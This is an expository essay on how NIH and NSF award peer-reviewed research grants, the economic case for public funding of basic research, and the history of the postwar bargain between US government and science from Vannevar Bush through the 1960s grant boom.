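# Peer-reviewed public grants for research without commercial output, and their use for AI safety

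## How a research grant is awarded, and why governments pay

A research grant is money that a funder gives to an institution, usually a university, so that a named researcher can carry out a proposed piece of work. Neither the institution nor the researcher owes the funder a product or a particular result. Governments pay for much of science this way, especially basic research, whose immediate aim is understanding rather than a product or practical use. In the United States, the two main civilian grant makers are the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for medicine and the biology behind it, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), for most other science and engineering. Both built up their grant programmes after the Second World War and use peer review, in which experts in a field assess proposals before the agency commits any money. Since 2023, governments have also made such grants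 for AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems.

The usual form is the project grant, which funds one proposed piece of research for a fixed period and is awarded by competition. NIH and NSF run that competition differently. To see how, suppose a university biologist wants three years of funding to find out how a soil bacterium repairs its DNA. She has no drug in mind, and no company has shown interest.

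### The proposal at NIH

The formal applicant is the biologist's university. Under the rules in NIH's *Award Management*, its signature on the application makes it accountable for the use of the money and the performance of the project. NIH staff check that the application is complete and then, as Vanderbilt University School of Medicine explains to its applicants, assign it to an institute within NIH and a study section. The institute may fund the work, and the study section is a panel of outside scientists that scores proposals.

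An NIH official runs the study section, but its members are mainly scientists from outside the federal government, according to the National Institute of Mental Health's *Peer Review Process*. *First-Level Peer Review* (archived in 2019), by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), says that study sections generally did not discuss roughly the bottom half of applications, unless a reviewer asked to discuss a particular one. Applicants whose proposals were not discussed received the written critiques but no overall score.

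If the biologist's proposal survives that cut, each member of the panel marks it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). According to the University of Arizona, NIH then multiplies the mean mark by ten, so a mean of 2.3 becomes an overall impact score of 23. It may also convert the score to a percentile, which is the approximate percentage of applications that did better in the same study section over the past year. If 12 per cent did better than 23, the proposal is at the 12th percentile. The conversion adjusts for some panels marking more generously than others.

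The application then goes to the institute's advisory council, a body of scientists and members of the public. NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process* calls this sequence "dual review", because the study section judges scientific merit and the council judges relevance to the institute's mission. For most applicants the council is the easier stage, and NIAID's *Second-Level Review* calls it "a small step" for anyone who already has a fundable score. The institute cannot fund an application without the council's recommendation. Under NIH's *2.4.4 Disposition of Applications*, the institute's director or a deputy then chooses which of the applications favoured by both bodies to fund.

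In practice, funding has depended mostly on the score, because many institutes set a payline, the score or percentile at which they stop funding ranked proposals. According to NIH (2025), about half of its institutes, centres and offices used to set one, but they would no longer rely on paylines from January 2026. To set its payline, an institute subtracted what it already owed on multi-year grants from its budget and estimated how many applications it would receive. The biologist would very probably be funded if the payline were at the 14th percentile, but very probably not if it were at the 10th.

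Funding was very probable rather than certain because institutes made exceptions in both directions. NIAID also kept a "gray zone". It explained in 2017 that it deferred many good applications that had just missed the line until later in the financial year, when it knew how much money was left. Even so, NIAID told applicants in that year's *First-Level Peer Review* that the impact score was "the most important factor for a funding decision". An applicant who fails can revise the proposal and resubmit it once.

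### The proposal at NSF

Now suppose that the biologist sends the same proposal to NSF. It lands with a programme officer, the agency employee who chooses reviewers, reads their advice and recommends awards. Programme officers are themselves scientists, engineers or educators. According to NSF's *Chapter III*, part of the agency's guide for applicants, the officer usually sends a proposal to between three and ten outside experts, who may write separately, meet as a panel, or do both. The biologist can suggest reviewers, and can name people she would rather avoid, though the officer need not follow her wishes. (NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) has since set the minimum at two reviewers, one of whom may be on NSF's staff.)

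Reviewers apply two criteria. Intellectual merit is the potential to advance knowledge, within the field or across fields. Broader impacts are the potential to benefit society and contribute to specific outcomes that society wants. NSF requires both, so the biologist cannot rely only on the intellectual merit of the DNA problem. For broader impacts, she might cite the students she will train or what DNA repair could reveal about antibiotic resistance. Under both criteria, reviewers also ask how original the idea is, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to assess success, whether the team is qualified, and whether it has the resources it needs.

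Once the reviewers have finished, NSF uses their reviews "along with other factors", according to its *How We Make Funding Decisions*. Those factors concern the whole set of grants that a programme holds. The officer may want different approaches to the same question, a risky project that could transform a field, or new capacity in a promising area. Suppose the officer can afford four grants, the reviewers' five favourite proposals all rely on the same laboratory technique, and the biologist ranks seventh with a different one. The officer can recommend her over some of the five. At an NIH institute with a payline, she would normally be turned down because she ranked seventh and there was money for only four.

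The programme officer sends the recommendation to a division director, who normally gives the final scientific approval. The two stages can take six months. A grants officer then reviews the business side, generally within 30 days, and only that person can commit federal money. A university that starts hiring after an encouraging call from the programme officer does so at its own risk. The programme officer can also negotiate the budget, and if it is cut by 10 per cent or more, the project must be scaled back to match. The biologist receives the reviews, with the reviewers' names removed, whether or not she wins the grant. If NSF turns her down, it also explains why.

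To a first approximation, an NIH institute with a payline funds the applications that reviewers rate highest. At NSF, a programme director, who is a civil servant with scientific training, builds a portfolio and treats the ratings as evidence. The National Science Board (2026), which governs NSF, found that competition with expert review is the best method for awarding funds, and also that programme directors "should be empowered in decision making and portfolio construction". These findings are compatible only if expert review is advisory. A study that compares review scores with later results therefore comes close to testing how an NIH institute with a payline chose its grants, but at NSF it would miss the programme director's contribution.

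### Other ways to pay for research

Governments can fund research through contracts instead of competitive grants. Under a contract, the buyer specifies the work and usually keeps some power to direct it. The United States ran its wartime medical research this way, as a managed programme with priorities set alongside the military. By contrast, when NIH opened its grants programme in 1946, its head, Cassius Van Slyke, wrote that a grant did not imply "any degree of Federal control, supervision, or direction of the research project" (quoted in Sampat, *Taking Stock*).

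A prize pays only after somebody has succeeded. The economist C. J. Hitch described something close to one in a comment printed with Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps would announce in general terms the aircraft it wanted. Companies built one to three prototypes with their own money, and the Air Corps flew them at Dayton. The winner got a production contract, and the losers lost what they had spent. By the late 1950s a new aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop. No company could risk that much, so companies competed with drawings and estimates instead. Hitch thought the drawback was that companies were naturally optimistic on paper and the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic proposals. Grant applicants also compete on paper, before doing the work,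 so there is reason to expect the same weakness in grant competitions.

Block funding goes to an institution as a lump sum, which the institution divides. Turner and Chubin (2020), in *The Changing Temptations of Science*, say roughly that a scientist with a university post in the 1930s drew on the department's budget and chose her own problems. They also recall a proposal to fund the person and leave the project open. James Conant, the president of Harvard, favoured it because he thought ten second-rate scientists could not do the work of one first-rate one. A government can also employ scientists in its own laboratories, as NIH does alongside its grants. The important choices are then whom to hire and what to assign them.

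A grant, unlike a prize, pays the researcher before the work is done, and she keeps the money if the idea fails. Arrow examined the same feature in military research contracts that covered a firm's costs plus a fixed fee. He conceded that these contracts led to abuses but gave three reasons for using them. Past performance affects who gets the next contract, so firms still have an incentive to do well. The buyer is also paying for something like a professional's best judgement, as a patient pays a doctor. And payment by results would expose the researcher to a risk that she has no good way to insure against. All three reasons apply to grants too, especially the last, because a university biologist has far less capital to absorb a loss than an aircraft company does.

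### Why firms do too little research

The standard economic case for taxpayers funding research like the soil bacterium project comes from Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Arrow's 1962 chapter. Both economists were then working with the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force.

Arrow started from the familiar economic result that competitive markets use resources efficiently if people can own and trade everything of value, if they can also trade away risk, and if production does not come in indivisible lumps. Research meets none of these conditions.

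The first problem is that inventors cannot fully insure against failed research. In an ideal economy, a farmer could secure an income whatever the weather by selling wheat-if-it-rains and wheat-if-it-does-not as separate goods. An inventor would need a similar contract that paid out if the research failed. But nobody can easily tell bad luck from lack of effort, and a fully insured inventor has little reason to succeed. A large corporation can partly insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow judged this an imperfect solution and expected firms to avoid risky research that was worth doing.

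The second difficulty is that knowledge is hard to keep to oneself. Anyone who buys a piece of information can reproduce it at almost no cost and become a rival seller. Knowledge also spreads when staff change jobs, and products on the market reveal something about how they were made. Patents help only in part. Arrow imagined that somebody discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists heat. To collect the full value, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who ever used the metal for that reason, everyone whom the discovery prompted to test related metals, and the users of those metals. No workable patent law could cover all these people. Information is also hard to sell because buyers cannot know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it.

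Economists use the term "spillovers" for the benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) gives the example of firms adopting another firm's product or process improvement without sharing its cost.

The third difficulty would remain even if patents were perfect. One person's use of a fact leaves no less of it for others, so once the fact exists, its efficient price is zero, or the cost of passing it on. Any higher price turns away people who could have used it. A firm earns money from a discovery by limiting its use, and Arrow pointed out that the more the firm succeeds, the more the discovery is underused.

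He also considered a case with no appropriation problem, in which an invention cuts the cost of making a product from c to c′ and the inventor can charge every producer a royalty. Producers can go back to the old method, so the price cannot rise above c. If the saving is modest, the inventor earns the most by setting the royalty at the full saving, c − c′. The price then stays at c and the inventor collects all the benefit that occurs, though buyers willing to pay more than c′ but less than c still go without. If the saving is very large, the inventor earns more by letting the price fall below c, and part of the gain passes to consumers. So even with an ideal patent, the inventor's reward falls short of the social benefit for the most important inventions. An established monopolist has an even weaker incentive to invent, because profits from a new method partly replace those it already earns.

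These problems are worst for basic research. Its results are used mainly in other people's research, so their value is hardest to estimate and payment for them is hardest to collect. A firm that funds basic research can usually profit only by keeping others from using the results, which slows the later research that gives them their value. Arrow concluded that research would get its proper share of resources only if the government, or another body that does not have to make a profit, paid for it.

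For example, a hypothetical research project costs 10 million and benefits society by 40 million, of which 6 million goes to the firm that pays for it.

- The firm compares 6 million with 10 million, sees a loss of 4 million, and declines.
- Society as a whole would have gained 30 million after costs.
- The spillover, 34 million, goes to people who would have paid nothing.

If the government pays the 10 million and publishes the result, society gains a net 30 million. If a patent instead raises the firm's return to 12 million, the firm does the research, but its charges drive away some users and the total benefit falls to, say, 30 million. After subtracting the 10 million cost, society gains 20 million, which is better than nothing but 10 million less than with free publication.

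The 40 million may also be an average. Suppose one project in ten is worth 400 million and the other nine are worth nothing. A firm that can afford only one has a 90% chance of losing its money, so it may refuse to fund it even if a patent makes the average return attractive. A government that funds a hundred can expect about ten successes.

### What the argument leaves open

The example assumes that the 40 million is known in advance, but no funder has that number. In principle, a government should spend on research until the last million does as much good there as it would elsewhere. Arrow recognized that this was hard to apply. He thought that in practice a government could at best estimate the returns on past research and adjust spending up or down, and that even those estimates would be formidably hard to make. Nelson later came to see a more basic difficulty. In *Reflections on "The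 Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he wrote that he and Arrow had treated the uncertainty of research too much like the odds in a lottery, when often nobody had even imagined the path that events would take.

The argument also applies only to research that private funders would not pay for themselves. If the firm in the example stood to earn 12 million without a grant, a public grant of 10 million would pay for research that was going to happen anyway. Even when a firm would not fund the research alone, the government need not cover the full cost. In the example, a subsidy of a little over 4 million would be enough to persuade the firm to go ahead. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public support for research, and uses empirical evidence to restore the presumption that markets alone provide too little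 research.

Nelson corrected himself on two further points. In 1959 he had assumed that nobody could patent the findings of basic research, but courts and patent offices have since allowed patents on purified proteins and isolated genes. He had also half accepted that basic researchers work with little thought of practical use, but his study of the transistor changed his mind. Much later surveys supported his new view. The academic fields that industrial research managers named as most helpful were mostly ones that seek deep understanding with practical problems in view, such as materials science and computer science. Research can therefore have a clear purpose even when it is far from yielding anything to sell, so "basic" is a less exact label than the theory suggests.

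Nelson's broadest criticism is that the poor performance of markets at a job is at best an incomplete explanation of why universities do it. He thought any fuller explanation had to look at how scientific communities work. He had made a start in his 1959 paper, where he observed that universities and public laboratories are much more used than firms to publishing what they find. That is a reason to send the money to universities, but not a basis for an agency to choose which university scientists should have it.

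The economic case for public funding offers very little guidance on which projects to choose. Arrow called "the decision as to which contracts to let" a more serious problem than how to pay for them, and reported Hitch's worry that governments avoid risky work and centralise too much. His one substantive hint is that funders should start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information comes in, since nobody can rank lines of research well at the start. That fits a programme officer who funds a varied set of projects better than it fits a payline, though Arrow discussed neither.

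The market-failure argument for public funding does not settle whether peers, officials, firms or a lottery should choose the projects. Atkinson (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, called for an end to investigator-led basic research as the dominant model, on the ground that competition with China demands a different system. Nelson's and Arrow's reasoning about spillovers does not refute his position. The case for leaving the choice to peers also depends on working scientists being able to tell from a written proposal which research deserves the money, and to choose better than the alternatives would.

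## The postwar bargain, 1940–1950

Before the Second World War, federal money for research went mainly to the government's own agencies and to the agricultural colleges. By 1950, federal agencies were paying university scientists in most fields, and those scientists had a large say in which work the money supported. This change rested on an understanding that government would pay for research, scientists would choose and police it, and society would benefit in time. Writers on science policy call this understanding the postwar bargain or the social contract for science.

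### Research under wartime contract

In June 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt put Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, in charge of a committee to develop new weapons. A year later the committee became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also directed. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens, 1994) names the other leading figures as James Conant of Harvard, MIT president Karl Compton, and Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Labs and the National Academy of Sciences.

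Bush left most of the country's scientists where they were, and OSRD managed the research from Washington while paying universities and firms to do it in their own laboratories. An ordinary government contract would not have suited research. An army that buys boots can specify the boot, take the lowest bid and demand a bond in case the supplier fails. In a letter of December 1945, which Owens quotes, Bush explained that neither party to a research contract knows what the work will find, how, or what it will cost. Such a contract therefore could not include specifications, competitive bids, performance bonds or restrictions on method. The contractor met the terms by applying its skill to the problem and reporting the results, and the government paid whether or not the problem was solved.

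A contract like that is already close to a grant. The main difference is that the government chose the problem. Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, compared wartime scientists to troops, and wrote that OSRD and other agencies had put them to work on "relatively narrow projects". The results were spectacular all the same. Kevles (1995), in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*, lists microwave radar, solid-fuel rockets, penicillin, the atomic bomb and the proximity fuse, which sets off a shell when it comes near its target. (The army took over the bomb project at the end of 1942.)

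People drew opposite lessons from this success. Some concluded that science does most good when the government sets the goals and coordinates the work. Others, including Bush, concluded that scientists do their best work outside government, and that the country had been relying on discoveries nobody had commissioned. Many scientists who had resented wartime control were receptive to this view.

### What Bush proposed

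In a letter of 17 November 1944, Roosevelt asked Bush how the government could release wartime knowledge, keep medical research going, aid research by public and private organisations, and find scientific talent among the young. Roger Pielke Jr., a scholar of science policy, writes in *A "Sedative" for Science Policy* that Bush drafted the letter himself. Kevles adds that he did so partly to head off a rival plan from Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia. Bush addressed his report to President Truman on 5 July 1945, and it was released publicly on 19 July, according to the National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020).

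Bush defined basic research as research "performed without thought of practical ends". It yields general knowledge, which applied research uses to solve particular problems. He compared this knowledge to capital, because industry draws on it to make new products. The United States had long relied on Europe for this knowledge, but Europe was now in ruins. Bush did not expect American firms to fill the gap, because basic research was "essentially noncommercial in nature". Nelson and Arrow later supplied the economic theory behind that claim.

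Bush also believed that some basic research was statistically certain to prove highly useful, but that nobody could accurately predict the results of any one investigation. If he was right, a government cannot order the discoveries it needs, but it can support many capable people and let them work on what he called "subjects of their own choice".

Bush's figures showed spending on applied research growing fastest. Between 1930 and 1940, yearly research spending by industry and government, nearly all of it for applied work, rose from $140 million to $309 million. Spending by colleges and universities rose from $20 million to $31 million, and spending by research institutes fell from $5.2 million to $4.5 million. Bush admitted that the categories were somewhat arbitrary. He proposed that the government start by spending about $10 million a year on basic research and on important applied research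 in the public interest, and raise this to perhaps $50 million after five years.

War research supported Bush's case less directly than its prestige suggested. He acknowledged that most of it had applied existing knowledge, but argued that this knowledge came from earlier basic research. Doctors had drawn on a large backlog of prewar findings, and many leaders of the radar work had studied the atomic nucleus before the war. These examples show that basic research can turn out to be useful, but not that scientists with no practical goal produce more useful knowledge than scientists with one. Bush's account of penicillin even favours direction at the later stages of research. He thought the government's coordination of the drug's development had got it to the troops in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have taken.

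To spend the money, Bush wanted Congress to create one independent agency, the National Research Foundation, covering medicine, the natural sciences and long-range military research. He laid down five principles for it:

1. Funds must be stable over a period of years, so that long programmes are possible.
2. The agency's members should be citizens who understand research and education, and their interest in its work and ability to promote it should be the only grounds for selecting them.
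3. The agency should support research through contracts or grants to outside organisations, and run no laboratories of its own.
4. Universities, colleges and research institutes must keep control of their own policy and staff, and of the method and scope of the research.
5. The agency must answer to the President and Congress, but it should have discretion over how to divide the money among institutions.

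None of the five principles covers how to choose between professors' proposals. The fourth protects a university from the government but leaves open who decides within it, and the fifth gives the agency discretion without a procedure for using it. Bush did expect scientists to learn that "good quality work will be followed by continuing support", which would mean judging people by their past work. That is easier than judging a plan. According to Sampat, the report even expressed doubt that an agency could reliably identify the best research if it received a large number of applications.

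Bush wanted quality to decide who got money, but his five principles left open how an agency should pursue it. The agency could use a panel of outside scientists, rely on its own staff's judgement, or give lump sums to good universities. Later admirers have made the report sound more definite. Carnegie Science, which Bush once headed, describes merit-based review as part of the model he laid out.

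### Kilgore's alternative

Kilgore was a small-town lawyer and an ally of organised labour who admitted his "utter, absolute ignorance" of science. He learned about it by holding wartime hearings on how to mobilise the country's technology. Kevles describes his plan as a social welfare approach, with the government planning research for purposes such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to the countryside. The government would spread at least part of the money in every field across the country. Kilgore also wanted to fund the social sciences, which many people then saw as a way to distribute the benefits of technology more fairly.

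He also worried about monopoly. According to Backhouse and Maas's *A Road Not Taken* (2017), he thought large firms had too much control over technology. His bills would have put representatives of different interest groups on the foundation's board and made the results of publicly funded science a national resource that firms could not patent.

Kilgore and Bush agreed that the government should fund research in peacetime, mainly through one agency, but disagreed about who should decide what the research was for. Kilgore's argument is strong. If taxpayers pay for research because it will benefit them, it is reasonable for their representatives to say which benefits they want. Wartime money had also gone heavily to a few institutions. Always funding the best researchers, wherever they were, would keep sending money to the same places, which could then hire more of the best researchers.

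Arrow later argued that charging for a discovery limits its use, which further supports Kilgore's position on patents. If a firm patents a discovery that the public paid for, the public also pays twice. But many discoveries need expensive development before they are useful, and a firm may refuse to fund it if competitors can copy the product.

Bush and his allies thought that Kilgore's bills would stifle research through bureaucratic interference. A government can direct research towards a goal such as rural electrification only if it knows which research will help, and Bush thought that it usually could not know this for basic research. He also believed that a small group of very able people made most of the progress in any field, a view that Kevles considers largely justified. If so, spreading money across the states would take some of it from the people most likely to succeed. Many scientists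 were also thinking of the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, where the state interfered with science.

The two plans were a little closer than the usual contrast suggests. In his report's chapter on medicine, Bush complained that a few large schools did most of the important work and recommended building up weaker ones, especially in regions with no strong medical research, although Kevles writes that the report made no mention of geographical distribution. Bush also limited his programme to the natural sciences, but wrote that it would be folly to expand them at the expense of the social sciences and humanities. However, he firmly rejected setting social goals for basic research and putting interest groups in charge of it.

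### The Bowman committee

Bush asked four committees to advise him. The geographer Isaiah Bowman of Johns Hopkins led the one on public and private research, which did the preparatory work for the report's chapter on science and the public welfare. Bush's biographer G. Pascal Zachary thought that most of the committees consisted of friends who shared Bush's ideas or would go along with them. Backhouse and Maas, who used staff papers to follow the work of Bowman's committee in the first four months of 1945, disagree.

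Those staff included two economists, Rupert Maclaurin and Paul Samuelson, and two historians of science, Henry Guerlac and I. Bernard Cohen. Many of the scientists on the committee were Bush's friends, but the staff argued for a different position, with support from some members. The staff did not get the report they wanted, but the committee would not have produced the same one without them. Bush told one member in March 1945 that he was leaving the work almost entirely to the committee. He did, however, keep the subject of patents for himself.

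The leading scientists also disagreed about the conditions in which science works best, though they all feared political control. Conant focused on gifted individuals, who needed freedom and good company. Compton focused on laboratory teams working on long experiments that needed planning, and he believed that creative people could do very well there. Backhouse and Maas trace this difference to the 1930s, when each man was promoting his own model of science. Leaving research to scientists could therefore mean leaving it to one professor or to the director of a large laboratory.

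### The veto and the 1950 Act

Congress took five years to create the foundation. In 1947 it passed a bill close to Bush's plan. The bill put the agency under part-time members from outside government, whose executive committee would have chosen its director. Truman vetoed it on 6 August. He explained in his memorandum of disapproval that he wanted a science foundation, but that this bill would have handed vital national policies and large sums of public money to people who were essentially private citizens. He also objected that most of the members would work for institutions that could apply for the foundation's grants, so people would suspect favouritism however honest the members were.

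That second objection applies to any system in which scientists distribute money to scientists. The people qualified to judge a proposal in a narrow field usually work in that field, and they may want money from the same fund. The 1947 bill would have given such people control of the whole agency. An agency can reduce this conflict of interest by letting them advise while an official accountable to the President decides, although the effect depends largely on how often the official follows their advice.

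The National Science Foundation Act, which Truman signed in May 1950, settled the matter along those lines. The President would appoint both the director and the members of a part-time National Science Board, with the Senate's consent. Bush got a civilian agency that funded basic research at outside institutions, while Kilgore got little of his programme beyond a director who answered to the President. The Act directed NSF to avoid undue concentration of research but did not require it to give each state a share. Congress did not explicitly add the social sciences to NSF's mandate until 1968, according to the foreword to the 2020 reprint of Bush's report.

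By then other agencies had taken over much of the work that Bush had wanted for his foundation. Kevles attributes about 90 per cent of federal spending on research and development to the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission, which dealt mostly with nuclear weapons. NSF's first grant, to the Institute for Cancer Research, was for $10,300. Owens thinks that Bush himself had helped other agencies take over this work. Contracting had let him mobilise quickly during the war because any agency with money could contract with a university or a firm. After the war, agencies went on doing so without central control.

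### How the agencies began to choose

NIH had played little part in wartime research, but while Congress argued, it manoeuvred skilfully to take over 46 of OSRD's unfinished medical contracts. These became the start of its grants programme. According to Sampat, NIH hired Cassius Van Slyke, a Public Health Service officer recovering from a heart attack, to run the programme. His superiors described the job as a sideline that would never need more than two hours a day. NIH's annual budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $81.1 million in 1955.

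Van Slyke advertised the programme in the journal *Science* in December 1946, promising researchers freedom from federal control and little paperwork. He also gave a practical reason for the freedom. During the war, scientists had often had to pass up promising side paths to reach their targets on time, but in normal research these quite often led to more important findings than the main line of work.

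The article also explained that study sections would give the first advice on which grants NIH should award. Three national advisory councils, one for NIH as a whole and one each for cancer and mental health, would then make recommendations to the Surgeon General, who awarded the grants. NIH still uses this basic two-stage process. Sampat finds the same pattern in the wartime Committee on Medical Research, the medical branch of OSRD. Study sections therefore derive at least as much from OSRD as from the report that argued for scientific freedom.

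Van Slyke had promised that NIH would not direct the research and would ask for few reports, so the agency could exercise judgement mainly in choosing whom to fund. Study sections gave the first assessment to outside scientists, which let NIH be selective without having its own officials tell researchers what to study. This worked well while the programme was small, but became harder as applications grew, a concern raised in the Bush report.

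The navy's Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, quickly began supporting university scientists, before NSF existed. Kevles lists astronomers, chemists, botanists, logicians and psychologists among them, along with nuclear physicists and computer scientists. The office relied more on its own scientific staff, who sought outside advice and backed people they thought capable. NSF's first director, Alan Waterman, came from the office, which may help explain why NSF's programme officers have more discretion than the staff of an NIH institute with a payline.

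Military funding therefore left academic scientists a surprising amount of freedom. Kevles says the Defense Department took leading academic scientists' advice on what to study, and funded the people and universities judged most capable, even when this concentrated the money in a few places. In this respect the department followed Bush's plan, although the foundation he proposed did not prevail. The arrangement still depended on a political choice to make national security the main reason for funding science, and later governments could choose differently.

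By 1947 scientists had begun to prefer grants to contracts. A report to Truman that year by his assistant John Steelman explained why in a passage that Owens quotes. A researcher with a grant chooses the problem, deals with fewer inspectors and has no obligation to find anything. The passage adds that "his proposal and his results are judged by his peers", and that a first grant implies a moral commitment to continue funding if the work is good. Steelman's report thus described peer judgement as an advantage to the researcher, and its use to reassure taxpayers came later.

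### Guston's two assumptions

The political scientist David Guston describes the bargain precisely in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. He begins with the problem that researchers know more about their work than their funders do. Suppose an agency is considering the biologist with the soil bacterium project. It cannot easily tell whether she is the best person to fund or, once she has the money, whether she is working hard and reporting her data honestly.

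Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard. Insurers face both. People who expect to fall ill are the keenest to buy health insurance, and a person with fire insurance has less reason to prevent a fire, or even a reason to start one. Insurers respond by paying for medical examinations and investigations, and by charging less to customers who reduce their risks. Guston thinks that the postwar government did very little of this for science. It trusted researchers, on two assumptions:

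- **Integrity.** Scientists would regulate themselves well enough to keep research honest, so the government did not need to police it.
- **Productivity.** Basic research would lead to applied research, then to new products and finally to social benefits, so research left to scientists would repay the public.

In an encyclopaedia entry, *Social Contract for Science*, Guston calls this the "automatic provision of scientific integrity and productivity". He does not think peer review was part of the original bargain, because there was no prominent consensus for it just after the war, which is consistent with the different practices of NIH and the navy. Peer review deals mainly with adverse selection. A study section can say that the biologist's plan is better than her rivals', but it cannot watch her carry it out, and its approval does not guarantee that anyone will use the result.

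The productivity assumption has drawn the heavier criticism. In *Beyond Basic and Applied* (1998), Pielke and Radford Byerly, a former chief of staff of the House science committee, compare it to a belief in a reservoir that scientists fill with knowledge and from which society draws what it needs. But nothing ensures that scientists following their curiosity will add the knowledge society needs, or add it in time. The benefits also depend on somebody using the knowledge, so doubling research spending need not double the benefit. The United States did prosper under this arrangement, but Pielke and Byerly note that the prosperity may have paid for the science, rather than resulted from it.

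### Did anyone agree to it?

Neither Bush nor Steelman mentioned a social contract in his report. In 1988, the physicist Harvey Brooks described its terms as a promise of social benefits in return for "an unusual degree of self-governance and financial support free of strings". Lisa Margonelli quotes him in *No Longer Free of Strings* (2025) and points out that the contract was never written down.

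The philosophers Robert Frodeman and Carl Mitcham reject the idea of a social contract for science in *Beyond the Social Contract Myth* (2000). They think it wrongly treats science and society as two parties making a trade, when both may be pursuing a common good. Their examples are atomic energy, which government and industry backed both to win the war and to advance knowledge and welfare, and the Lewis and Clark expedition. When President Jefferson asked Congress for $2,500 for the expedition in 1803, he stressed its commercial advantages, such as a possible Northwest Passage and the capture of the British fur trade, but in his private instructions to Meriwether Lewis he emphasised the scientific discoveries.

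The Jefferson example supports Frodeman and Mitcham less than they suppose. Jefferson gave Congress, which paid for the expedition, a different reason for it than he gave Lewis, who led it. The two aims were compatible, but it would be natural to describe the result as an exchange in which Congress paid for trade routes and Lewis got the chance to study plants.

Pielke and Byerly, by contrast, treat the contract as real and want to renegotiate it. But Pielke's account of how Bush used the word "basic" gives a better reason to doubt that the parties ever agreed. In his 1970 memoir, which Pielke quotes, Bush recalled that with some members of Congress it was best to say "basic" rather than "fundamental", because they could easily see that earlier science had been basic to the atomic bomb. Politicians understood basic research as the foundation for useful things, while scientists understood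 it as what they had previously called pure research, done for the sake of knowledge. If so, the two sides approved the same words while expecting different things. Pielke and Byerly think their expectations overlapped enough to satisfy both sides as long as budgets were growing.

The events of the 1940s also suggest that the government accepted only part of the supposed bargain. Van Slyke promised in print, on behalf of a federal agency, that scientists could run their own projects. But Truman refused to let scientists run the agency that handed out the money, and Congress accepted his position in 1950. On the scientists' side, Bush predicted great benefits from research, but no body of scientists promised to deliver them.

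The political scientist James Savage, whom Margonelli also quotes, replied to these doubts that the idea had given academic scientists a language for making policy, which they used to claim many of the rights of an equal party. The philosopher Heather Douglas told Margonelli that the contract was "a useful myth" that kept money coming while protecting science from politics, but damaged relations between scientists, politicians and the public.

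Savage's reply is convincing for later decades, but less so for the 1940s. Frodeman and Mitcham wrote in 2000 that talk of a social contract had become popular only in the previous two decades, which would be too late to have influenced Van Slyke or Truman. The beliefs behind the phrase already existed, since Bush thought basic research would bring practical benefits and Steelman thought the government would have to rely on scientists' integrity. For the period up to 1950, the postwar bargain is best understood as later writers' name for those beliefs and for the practices of a few agencies.

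## How peer review came to stand for accountability, 1950–1997

When NIH and NSF began making grants to universities, they had to look for applicants. Fred Stone, who worked for NIH around 1950, recalled that it "wasn't anything to travel 200,000 miles a year". The economist Paula Stephan writes in *The Endless Frontier: Reaping What Bush Sowed?* (2013) that NIH approved 65 per cent or more of early applications, and that an average grant was worth about $9,000 and lasted about a year. An agency with such a high approval rate seldom has to explain its choices. Over the next 25 years, budgets and applications grew enormously, and Congress began to ask how grants were chosen.

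### Growth on grant money

Grants soon paid for more than experiments. They included an allowance for indirect costs, which are university expenses shared by many projects, such as buildings, heating and administration. NIH refused to raise this allowance above 8 per cent in 1951, but raised it to 15 per cent in 1956 and 25 per cent in 1958. NIH would also pay part of a professor's salary on request. NSF regarded salaries as the university's responsibility and generally paid them for only two months in the summer, but it relented in 1960. By 1968–69, almost half of US medical school faculty received some of their salary from the federal government.

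Grants also paid for students. Bush had treated research and training as separate activities, with fellowships to fund training. But professors began hiring graduate students as research assistants on their grants, so the same grants funded both research and training. In 1966 NSF supported almost 11,000 graduate students, about a third of them as assistants.

The political scientist Frank Laird (2020), in *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems*, argues that project grants encouraged universities to expand. A good proposal from anywhere could win a grant, so universities that had done little research could build laboratories, hire ambitious scientists and compete, and many did. According to Stephan, the number of universities, medical schools and colleges with NIH grants rose from about 120 in 1948 to 330 in 1971. The number of institutions with NSF grants rose from 75 in 1953 to 314 in 1971,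 and the share of the money going to the ten largest recipients fell from 42 per cent to a little over 30 per cent. Laird points out that competition on merit had spread research money around the country, as Kilgore, but not Bush, had wanted.

Students whose training was paid for by grants later sought grants of their own. Suppose 100 professors apply for 50 grants, so half succeed, and each professor trains two students who later apply themselves. The next generation then has 200 applicants. If the budget has doubled, the agency can make 100 grants and half the applicants still succeed. If the budget has stayed the same, only a quarter succeed, even though the proposals are just as good.

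For a while the budget kept up with demand. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, federal support for university research nearly quadrupled in real terms within about a decade. But the number of doctorates in science and engineering tripled during the 1960s, and proposals to NSF's biology division rose from about 300 in 1952 to 2,462 in 1968. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price warned that if science kept growing at this rate, there would soon be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog, and the first budget cuts came not long afterwards.

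When funding began to grow more slowly, nothing made universities slow their growth too. No one in the United States decides how many scientists the country should train, and a university that shrank its doctoral programme would lose status while its rivals kept applying for grants. More money brings only temporary relief. Congress doubled NIH's budget from $13.1 billion to $26.4 billion in the five years to 2003, but Laird reports that the share of NIH applications that succeeded fell from about a third in the late 1990s to slightly less than a fifth in the decade before he wrote.

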